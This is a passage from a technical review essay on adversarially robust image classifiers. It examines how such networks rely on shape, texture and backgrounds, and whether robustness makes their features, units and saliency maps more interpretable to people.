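Blurring brought CLIP closer to people than Imagen was, without retraining or a generative goal. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy by six percentage points. Wolff and colleagues suspect that some such loss is unavoidable, because a network more accurate than people must use features that people don't. The other two generative models did not beat the best ordinary networks on error consistency. Together, these results are strong evidence that most of Imagen's advantage came from losing fine detail.

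Wolff and colleagues attribute the benefit of blurring to the short viewing time. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is insensitive to fine detail at that duration. The best blur closely matched this loss of sensitivity. The result may therefore not hold for longer viewing, when people can use finer detail.

High shape bias is also a weaker sign of human-like vision than it seems. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also found that networks can reach human levels of shape bias without being generative. Its most shape-biased network reached 94% after training on pictures altered, for instance by blurring, to imitate how human sight develops.

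Generative classifiers may also rely less on misleading shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that an ordinary classifier learns little more from a training picture once a shortcut gives it the right answer, whereas a generative one has to keep learning about the rest of the picture. In one test, classifiers had to recognise blond hair in a collection with very few blond men, so they could use being a man as a shortcut to "not blond". Accuracy on the group with the worst results was 50.5% after ordinary training and 69.4% for the generative classifier. A simpler method that rebalances the classes reached 68.9%, but on a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds the generative classifier scored 79.4% and none of the other methods exceeded 33%.

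That is encouraging for anyone who wants a network to classify a picture by the frog rather than the pond, but the study didn't compare the classifiers with people. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that one such classifier was less likely than an ordinary one to give an object the typical colour of something else in the picture, but its accuracy on single objects was 77.6%, compared with 95.8% for the ordinary one. Reznik and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to test whether generative classifiers divide ImageNet's classes more as people do.

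## Which parts of an image robust networks rely on

A robust network could label most photographs as people do and still recognise cats partly by the sofas they sit on. To find out whether it uses ears and tails, researchers have to identify the individual features its answers depend on and check whether those features are part of the animal.

### Labelling a robust network's features

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to do this checking. The researchers examined the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 3. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of these units' outputs. For each class, they averaged each unit's output over the training photographs that the network assigned to that class, then multiplied the average by the unit's weight to get its contribution to the score. They kept the five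 units that contributed most. This selection takes into account how much the network's answers depend on each unit, which earlier pictures of single units had not shown.

Five online workers judged whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs altered to increase its output, along with a definition of the class and three examples. The researchers called the unit a "core" feature if most workers chose the main object, and a "spurious" feature if most chose either of the other answers.

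The study covered 232 classes with five units each, or 1,160 class-unit pairs. Workers judged 160 of these (13.8%) to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Tree branches were a spurious feature of both "titi", a monkey, and "junco", a bird.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five features per class. The share of spurious features was similar, at 630 out of 5,000 (12.6%). Of the 1,000 classes, 357 had at least one spurious feature, and in 15 all five were spurious. These figures probably understate the problem, because spurious features in the first study were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, and nobody labelled the features ranked below fifth.

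A core feature isn't necessarily one that people use. The workers decided whether a feature belongs to the object, so the colour of a cat's fur would count as core even though people can recognise a cat in a black-and-white photograph. People presumably use some spurious features too. Singla and colleagues mention photographs of matchsticks in which a bright flame hides the stick. The flame is spurious by their definition, but it is good evidence that there is a matchstick.

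Other cases fit less well with the claim that robust features are the ones people use. One unit that seems to respond to mountains was core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "marmot", "ski" and "alpine ibex". People don't need to see a mountain to recognise a marmot. The researchers didn't check whether each unit's response is itself robust, but a small alteration is unlikely to hide a mountain, because it fills much of the photograph.

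### Backgrounds and the choice of budget

Standard networks use such cues too. Singla and Feizi tested a standard ResNet-50 on photographs of drakes (male ducks), which it normally classified with 95.4% accuracy. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when they added noise to any spurious feature, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when they added noise to any core feature, such as the bird's head. So we can't tell from the labelled units alone whether robust training makes networks rely more or less on backgrounds.

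To compare networks, Singla and colleagues used a score called relative core sensitivity:

(A_core − A_spurious) / (2 × min(Ā, 1 − Ā)).

A_core is the network's accuracy when noise covers everything except the core regions, A_spurious is its accuracy when noise covers only the core regions, and Ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies for a network with that average, which adjusts the score for differences in how well networks tolerate noise. If the two accuracies are 60% and 30%, the average is 45% and the score is 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33.

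Adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, even though the researchers had located the core regions using units from a robust ResNet-50, which if anything should have favoured robust networks. But the drop is small compared with the difference between convolutional networks, which averaged 0.41, and transformers, which averaged 0.23. Some of the best robust networks are now transformers, so results from robust ResNets may not describe them well.

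Moayeri and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 20 robust networks. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Two of their tests changed the background directly.

ImageNet-9, which groups photographs into nine broad classes, can be used to test how much a network relies on backgrounds. Each object is placed on a background from another photograph, and the test measures how much accuracy the network loses when the backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more than the standard network with the same architecture, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. The standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

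The other test, Waterbirds, uses pictures of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, the scene matches the bird's habitat. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. When the scene didn't match, all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones. The losses mostly grew with the perturbation budget.

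This is strong evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds in ResNets. Five more architectures trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 gave the same result. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is mixed. Some ℓ∞-trained versions of a wider ResNet-50 relied on backgrounds less than the standard version. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this.

Low accuracy might explain part of the effect. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classifies 56.13% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard ResNet-50, and a network that often fails to recognize the bird may rely on the water instead. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on unusual photographs by its accuracy on ordinary ones. For blurred or noisy photographs, the ratio was about the same in robust and standard networks. For ObjectNet, a collection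 of household objects photographed in unfamiliar settings and positions, it was lower in robust networks. This suggests that the drop comes from the changed backgrounds rather than a general weakness, although ObjectNet also changes the viewing angle.

The theory behind these experiments is the model in which a learner reduces an adversary's power by splitting its weight between core and spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues prove that the average loss under attack is

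c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖)²,

where σ is the typical error without an attack, ε is the budget, w is the list of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. With a small budget, the learner does best by keeping σ low, which means using the core features. With a large budget, keeping the weights small matters more. Against an ℓ1 adversary only the largest weight counts, so the learner ends up spreading its weight evenly. If three of the five features are spurious, they eventually receive 60% of the squared weight.

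In the model, core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is a reasonable assumption for backgrounds but not for an object's colour. The model may also explain why ℓ∞ training had less effect on some tests. Under it, a background helps against an ℓ∞ adversary only if its signal is stronger than the object's. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that this is less common with 1,000 classes than with ten, because many of the 1,000 have similar backgrounds.

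A spurious feature can improve a robustness score. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were usually redder and the other five greener, then trained networks in the standard way. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, far more than an attack with a typical ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) could undo. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate, and their advantage was up to four times as large on attacked pictures as on unattacked ones. The test pictures had the same tints, so a network could resist attacks partly by using a colour that has nothing to do with the object.

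### From texture towards shape

Other experiments compared cues within the object, such as its shape and texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the pictures that researchers use to measure shape bias, in which the two conflict. Standard convolutional networks classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people saw a cat.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training reduces this preference for texture. They repainted photographs in the styles of random paintings, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shapes. They then tested each network on repainted versions of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a standard network classified 7.25% of them correctly, and adversarially trained networks classified 15.07%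 to 21.05%. The gain was smaller on Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs, where accuracy rose from 16.83% to between 19.75% and 22.53%. They also stopped training a standard network early, so that its ordinary accuracy was about as low as a robust network's. It scored 7.16% on Tiny ImageNet and 9.75% on Caltech-256, so low ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the gain.

However, the gain didn't closely follow robust accuracy. Two of the Tiny ImageNet networks, trained against a one-step attack, had a robust accuracy of at most 0.13% under a stronger attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They still classified 15.07% and 20.22% of the repainted pictures correctly.

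Later work also found this shift. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) found that a robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of repainted ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 11.4% for a standard one. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and robust versions of three architectures, using an ℓ2 budget of 3 for the robust versions. The table gives each network's shape bias and its accuracy on altered photographs whose originals both versions had classified correctly.

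| Network | Shape bias | Silhouettes | Photographs cut into squares and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 26.4% | 7.7% | 34.6% |
| AlexNet, robust | 65.3% | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 25.1% | 10.2% | 49.7% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 65.6% | 24.1% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 22.2% | 4.0% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 70.4% | 22.3% | 34.5% |

Robust training therefore brings these networks' shape bias much closer to that of people, which is about 96% on such pictures. But the robust networks still misclassified at least three quarters of the silhouettes.

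A preference for coarse patterns would explain both the shift towards shape and the reliance on backgrounds, because an object's outline and a background such as a stretch of water are both coarse patterns. When Zhang and Zhu removed the fine detail from photographs, a robust network classified 71.1% of them correctly and a standard one 15.8%. When they kept only the fine detail, the robust network classified 3.6% correctly and the standard one 16.5%.

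The shift may also depend on which perturbations a network is trained against. Zhang and Zhu trained another network against an adversary that warps pictures slightly instead of changing pixel values. This network was about as vulnerable to pixel attacks as a standard one. The average distance between its attribution maps was also close to the standard network's and much higher than the usual robust networks'. Zhang and Zhu left further interpretation of such networks to future work, so it isn't clear whether this one preferred shape to texture.

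### Outlines are not parts

A network can use an object's shape without using any part that people would name. Suppose one network detects two pointed ears above a round face, and another measures only how wide the animal is compared with its height. Both might classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat. Telling the two networks apart would require removing the ears and leaving the rest of the outline unchanged, which none of these experiments did.

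Shape bias also leaves out every picture that the network classified as neither the shape nor the texture. Chen and colleagues used 1,200 pictures, but their networks classified only 669 to 877 of them as one or the other. A higher shape bias also doesn't guarantee that a network's mistakes will be more like people's. When Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures, its shape bias rose but its errors matched people's less closely.

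More direct evidence about parts comes from the networks' internal units. Chen and colleagues used a method called Network Dissection, which compares where a unit is active with regions that people have outlined and named, using about 1,400 names for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The score for each name is the area where the unit's activity and the named regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active over 200 pixels and 100 of them fall on a dog that covers 300, the score for "dog" is 100/400, or 0.25. Each unit gets the name with the highest score.

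Chen and colleagues found that the robust GoogLeNet had 26% fewer part detectors and 20% fewer object detectors than the standard one, but 34% more texture detectors and 102% more colour detectors. If robust training taught networks to use ears and tails, we might expect more part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs and 13 fewer for cats than the standard one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

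A stronger preference for shape also went with fewer object and part detectors in ResNet-50s trained without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81.37% and fewer of these detectors than an ordinary ResNet-50. Further training on ordinary photographs restored the detectors and made the network prefer texture 79.7% of the time.

This doesn't prove that robust networks ignore parts, because a unit's name describes only some of what it does. Chen and colleagues switched units off one at a time and counted how many answers changed. In a standard AlexNet, a unit named after a texture, "spiralled", helped the network recognise clocks and cars by their shape. In the robust AlexNet, texture units mattered about equally for answers based on shape and answers based on texture. A network could therefore detect an ear by combining several simple units,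 without having one unit for ears.

The results are also compatible with the workers' finding that most of a robust network's important features are core. For example, a patch of orange fur is part of the main object, but Network Dissection would probably classify it as a colour or a texture.

### The regions people mark as important

People can also show directly which parts of an object matter to them. The ClickMe dataset comes from an online game in which a player marks useful parts of a photograph and a partner tries to name the object from those parts alone. For each of nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs, averaging over players gives a map of how often people chose each pixel. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used these maps in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. People mostly marked animals' faces and the working parts of objects, such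 as the blade of a shovel, and marked little of the background.

The researchers compared the maps with the gradients of 84 networks, including 13 trained to resist noise or adversarial examples. They measured agreement by rank correlation and divided it by 0.66, the typical correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The best network, an ordinary DenseNet121, reached only 38% of the human level, and no robust network exceeded that. As a check, they also compared each map with the average of all the maps, which favours the middle of the picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with the maps better than this average did.

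Among the more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had 22% agreement. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that this pattern remains after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, so noise in the gradients doesn't fully explain it.

ClickMe is an imperfect record of human vision because each player's partner is a neural network, and players might learn to mark whatever helps it. But Fel and colleagues found the same decline with an earlier version of the game, in which both players were people. They also ran an experiment that came closer to testing which features people use. They showed 199 participants between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in a picture, against a background of noise, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether it contained an animal. Again, the more accurate networks were less like people.

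In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at robust networks. They attacked 283 networks using 1,000 photographs, each from a different class. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that altered the network's answer, then checked whether the change fell mainly where people had marked the object. If a network recognised monkeys by their faces, as people tend to, the attack should mostly change the face.

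Networks that needed larger changes to be fooled usually had attacks that matched people's maps less well. Four adversarially trained ResNets were partial exceptions, because they needed large changes and their attacks matched the maps moderately well. But their attacks altered the surroundings at least as much as the object. This fits the results with swapped backgrounds. It is weaker evidence, though, because an attack, like a gradient, shows where a network is sensitive and not how much it relies on each region.

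Networks agreed with people more when they were trained directly on which image regions matter to people. The neural harmonizer, a training method from Fel and colleagues, penalizes a network when its gradients differ from people's maps of these regions, comparing the two at several levels of detail. In the study by Linsley and colleagues, attacks on harmonized networks matched the maps better than attacks on any other network, often distorting a monkey's face and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. A harmonized ResNet-50 was 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one and agreed with people more, though some of that agreement is unsurprising because it had trained on the same kind of map. It was also less robust, with an average change of 14.69 needed to fool it, compared with 23.95 for the adversarially trained network.

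Singla and colleagues also used core regions in training, adding noise outside them in some pictures and penalising gradients there. This raised accuracy from 52.02% to 63.86% when noise covered the surroundings, without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. Both methods draw on people's judgements about either which regions of a photograph are useful or which of a network's units respond to the object. An ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation set contains no such information.

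## Whether robustness can stand in for interpretability

Finding out whether people understand a network is slow and expensive. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) estimates that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers from people and cost about $25,000. Measuring robust accuracy takes only a computer. If robust networks were reliably easier to understand, developers could report robust accuracy instead of running tests with people.

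### The faithfulness argument

Ilyas and colleagues give the best reason to expect a connection between robustness and interpretability. An explanation of a network's answer is faithful if it describes what the network relied on, and meaningful if people can make sense of it. Suppose a network gives a picture a "cat" score of 10, of which 6 comes from the ears and 4 from a faint pattern that looks like static. An explanation that smooths away fine detail will show the ears, so it is meaningful, but it leaves out 40% of the score. An explanation that includes everything is faithful, but people can't make sense of the part that looks like static.

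Better explanation methods can't fix this, because the problem is in the network. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model "cannot be pursued independently from the training of the models themselves". This is a good criticism of methods that tidy up a standard network's explanations. It implies that training has to change, but not that adversarial training is enough.

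Some interpretability researchers argue that non-robust features and uninterpretable ones are usually the same. Their main evidence is that methods for improving robustness tend to improve interpretability, and vice versa. For example, Boopathy and colleagues made networks robust by stabilising their attribution maps. But both improvements could come from smoothness, which makes networks harder to attack and their gradients easier to read, regardless of which features they use.

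Even if every non-robust feature were incomprehensible, removing them all would not guarantee an interpretable network, because some of the remaining robust features might also mean nothing to people. Others might be easy to understand but irrelevant, like the ruler in the skin-cancer photographs. A network that relies on the ruler can still be interpretable, since "it relied on a ruler" is a faithful and meaningful explanation. But someone who sees an understandable explanation might wrongly assume that the network's answers have a sound basis.

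Removing non-robust features isn't always necessary for interpretability either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock. The network converts each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. People don't add this way, and the features are fragile, but the researchers understood them well enough to write down an attack without computing gradients. For the sum 0 + 0, their attack needed a change of ℓ2 length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for a gradient search and 0.97 for changing a single input value.

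They then trained the network to resist small changes. Accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 rose from 0% to 85%, but somewhat larger changes still fooled it by disturbing the same frequencies. Robustness improved a great deal while the mechanism, and people's understanding of it, stayed the same. This is a tiny network with a mathematical task, and the attacks used inputs it would never receive in normal use. For photographs, where fragile features often look like noise, removing them may well be necessary in practice.

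### Naming a network's units

One way to measure interpretability directly is to count how many of a network's units match a concept people have a word for. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2019) did this with Network Dissection, which Chen and colleagues later used on robust networks.

They trained three networks on ImageNet photographs and on versions of them altered by a one-step attack. They also penalised any difference between a network's internal features for the two versions, which plain adversarial training does not do. The table shows the percentage of units that matched a concept. The last column is for photographs altered to push the network towards the label it gave the lowest probability.

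| Network | Textures | Objects and parts | All concepts | All concepts, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 13.3% | 23.8% | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 20.7% | 20.7% | 42.2% | 35.2% |
| VGG-16, standard | 11.9% | 44.8% | 62.4% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 18.0% | 39.5% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 12.7% | 38.1% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 21.3% | 40.6% | 69.8% | 26.7% |

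On ordinary photographs, all three networks gained units that matched a concept, but most of the gain was in textures. AlexNet and VGG-16 lost units that matched objects and parts. Chen and colleagues found a similar shift in GoogLeNet after ordinary adversarial training. So a network can end up with more units that match a concept but fewer that detect anything like a tail or an ear.

The gain on altered photographs is larger and probably more useful. Naming a unit amounts to predicting when it will be active. In the standard VGG-16, attacks cut the share of units that matched any concept from 62.4% to 13.0%, so most of those predictions failed. After adversarial training, the share under attack fell only to 40.3%.

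Dong and colleagues found the same pattern with a second measure, which scores each unit by whether the images that activate it show the same class or closely related ones. For ResNet-18, adversarial training changed the average score little over all images (0.0261 before and 0.0251 after) but raised it from 0.0133 to 0.0206 on adversarial images. Adversarial training thus seems to make a unit's existing interpretation hold in more circumstances, rather than make the unit more interpretable.

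These networks were only mildly robust. ResNet-18's accuracy against a weak one-step attack rose from 4.41% to 27.56%, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 66.30% to 54.01%. Stronger training might change the figures.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

A name from a fixed list doesn't show that a person understands a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested understanding by asking people to make predictions. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

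The study covered nine networks, with about 84 randomly chosen units from each and 30 answers per unit. The researchers included a robust ResNet-50 because earlier work had suggested that robustness helps people understand units. The example images were real photographs in one version of the task and synthetic images, computed to make the unit as active as possible, in the other.

With synthetic images, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on it than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet. With real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Real photographs helped far more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

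If adversarial training had made the units much easier to understand, the improvement should also have appeared with real photographs. More likely, it improved the synthetic images, which researchers compute from the network's gradients. This helps anyone who uses such images, but they are only one interpretability tool. A modest improvement in the units could still have gone undetected, because the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points.

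The task was also easy, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of a unit's range. When the researchers used less extreme photographs for two other networks, people's accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. They did not test the robust network this way, so we don't know whether people understand its units any better in less extreme cases.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a further problem with the task. People can choose correctly by working out what a unit does *not* respond to. To check this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer called ViT-B/32. In the original study, ResNet-50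 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, so allowing for these baselines reverses their order. The check did not include the robust ResNet-50, whose baseline could be higher or lower, so its similar score on real photographs is harder to interpret.

### A better test without robust networks

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. Both test features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the network. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image of it, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in their own words.

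A click needs careful scoring, because hitting a feature that covers half the picture is easier than hitting one that covers an eye. Let p be the share of pixels with less activity than the one clicked, and p_μ the share with less than the average activity. For clicks above the average, the score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ).

If 70% of pixels have below-average activity and the clicked pixel is more active than 94% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.9. A click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5, whatever the size of the feature.

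The study used about 13,400 answers from 377 people. An ordinary ViT-B trained with labels did best, with a median click score of 86 out of 100. Four networks trained on broader data for general use scored between 71 and 79.7. People's descriptions of ViT-B's features also fitted the images better, scoring 0.273 compared with 0.253 to 0.266 for the other four. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19 on this scale.

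None of these networks had adversarial training, so the study can't show how robust networks would compare. It still gives reason to be wary of convenient substitutes for interpretability. Neither a network's accuracy on ImageNet nor how well the image regions it used matched the regions people use predicted its click score. People's confidence was also misleading, because they were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the network with the lowest click score.

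Two properties did predict the scores. Networks scored higher if their features were active in small, well-defined areas (a rank correlation of 0.91), or if they grouped very different things, such as animals and plants, as people do (0.84). These correlations come from only six networks and could easily change. But if features active in small areas are easier to understand, robust training might lower the scores, since robust ResNets tend to favour coarse patterns such as stretches of water. Testing a robust network with the same two tasks would show whether it does.

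### Superposition

Robust training could also make features easier to tell apart without changing what they respond to. A layer of a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activity. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of the others. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

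a_j + Σ a_i (f_i · f_j),

where a_j is the true strength of the feature, the sum runs over the other features, and f_i · f_j measures how much directions i and j overlap. The sum is interference. It does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and the network filters out any "cat" signal below 0.4. An ordinary picture with three of these features fully active adds 0.3 to the signal, which is below the threshold. An adversary who raises all 100 features by 0.05 adds 0.5, and the network detects a cat. The alteration would look like noise to a person, because the 100 features have nothing to do with cats or with one another.

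Superposition also makes units harder to interpret, because a unit that helps store several features responds to several unrelated things. If adversarial training reduced superposition, it would make networks more robust and their units easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this may be the main reason robust networks seem more interpretable.

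They extended a 2022 experiment by Elhage and colleagues, using a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network stores. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

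To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of ResNet-18, one standard and three trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But a robust network's activity may simply vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

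### Doubts about the toy models

The 2022 experiment showed only that superposition and vulnerability rise together. An adversary also has more features to attack in a network that stores more of them, which could explain the correlation even if the overlap between features didn't matter.

Stevinson and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 and forced the signals for its ten classes through a narrow layer of 10, 5, 3 or 2 dimensions. The number of classes stayed the same, so only the crowding changed. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two, and robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion.

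Their toy networks show how the attacks work. To change the answer from class j to class k, the best attack alters each input value i in proportion to

v_i · (v_k − v_j),

where v_i is the direction in which the network stores that value, and v_j and v_k are the directions of the two classes. An input that has nothing to do with either class should therefore change whenever its direction overlaps with theirs. Attacks found by gradient search matched this formula almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

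Another doubt concerns how Elhage and colleagues measured superposition. They added up the squared weights and divided by the number of hidden units. In many networks, doubling all the weights in a layer would quadruple this measure without changing any classification. But the toy network uses the same weights to store features and to rebuild them, so doubling the weights would ruin its output. A finer measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights also broadly agreed with the first. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the toy result, but it is a good reason not to use the measure on ordinary networks.

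The initial size of the weights could also matter, since standard software sets it according to a layer's width. Every hidden layer in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks had 20 units, so differences in width can't explain their results.

The last objection comes from a 2022 study of real networks, in which Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers have to crowd their features together, the superposition account seems to predict the opposite. One reply is that a deep network with the same total number of units has more layers to spread its features over, so it may have no more superposition overall. But any single narrow layer that passes on the same information must still pack it more densely, so the finding remains a problem for the view that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. The clock-arithmetic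 network is also a problem for that view, because its features don't overlap and it is still easy to attack.

### Robust training can add features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to find features and gave each a share p_i of the layer's total activity. They then counted the "effective" features as

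F = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i ).

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some cases and reduced it in others. When small networks distinguished only two classes of digits or clothes, the number rose, at most to about double. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers ended up with up to four times as many as before.

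Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while a network with little spare capacity does so by dropping some. This could reconcile their results with Gorton and Lewis's, since a ResNet-18 learning 1,000 ImageNet classes has much less spare capacity than one learning ten. The two teams also measured different things, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Some results remain unexplained, such as feature counts that rose with mild adversarial training and fell with stronger training.

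If robust networks were easier to understand only because they had fewer features to disentangle, we would expect the number of features to fall whenever a network was made robust. Bereska and colleagues suggest instead that the added features might be richer and more like those people use, or that interpretability might improve only in crowded networks. They didn't measure interpretability, so they couldn't choose between these explanations.

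In any case, less superposition would not bring a network's features closer to the ones people use. Suppose a standard network has two units that each respond to a mixture of frogs' eyes and green water. After robust training, one unit responds only to eyes and the other only to water. Both units are now easy to name, and a sparse autoencoder would find the two features easily. But the network still uses the water to recognise frogs, perhaps as much as before. Separating the features helps people notice this problem, provided they check how much weight the network gives the water.

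### A clean map and a wrong conclusion

Most people who want an explanation will look at an attribution map, also called a saliency map, rather than study individual units. The whiskers example showed that a gradient can hide a network's reliance on the background. An attribution map can do the same even when the network is robust, as another invented example shows.

A network sorts photographs of cows and camels. It uses the animal's outline, scored +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the ground, scored +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Its total score is

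outline + 3 × ground,

and it answers "cow" if the total is positive. In 95% of the photographs, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. A cow on grass scores 4. A cow on sand scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network calls it a camel. The network is right 95% of the time.

It is also very robust. Suppose an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can shift the outline feature by 0.1 and the ground feature by 0.13. The total then moves by at most about 0.5. Every photograph scores at least 2 in one direction or the other, so no attack changes a prediction, and robust accuracy is also 95%.

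The outline adds 1 to the score for a cow on grass, spread over 500 pixels, so each pixel adds 0.002. The grass adds 3, spread over 30,000 pixels, so each pixel adds 0.0001. On the map, the outline is therefore 20 times as bright as the grass. A user who sees a clear cow on a dark background and a high robustness score concludes that the network recognises cows by their shape. The user might then trust it with photographs from a dry region, where it would misclassify most cows as camels.

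More attacks wouldn't reveal the mistake, and neither would more maps of similar photographs. Automatic measures of map quality would probably miss it too. Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, used three kinds:

- Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly. The cow map would barely change.
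- Faithfulness is whether removing the pixels with the highest scores lowers the network's output as the map predicts. It would, because the map is correct for every pixel.
- Complexity is how many pixels the explanation involves. The cow map might do poorly on this, because three quarters of the score is spread thinly over the grass, but the measure wouldn't tell the user where to look.

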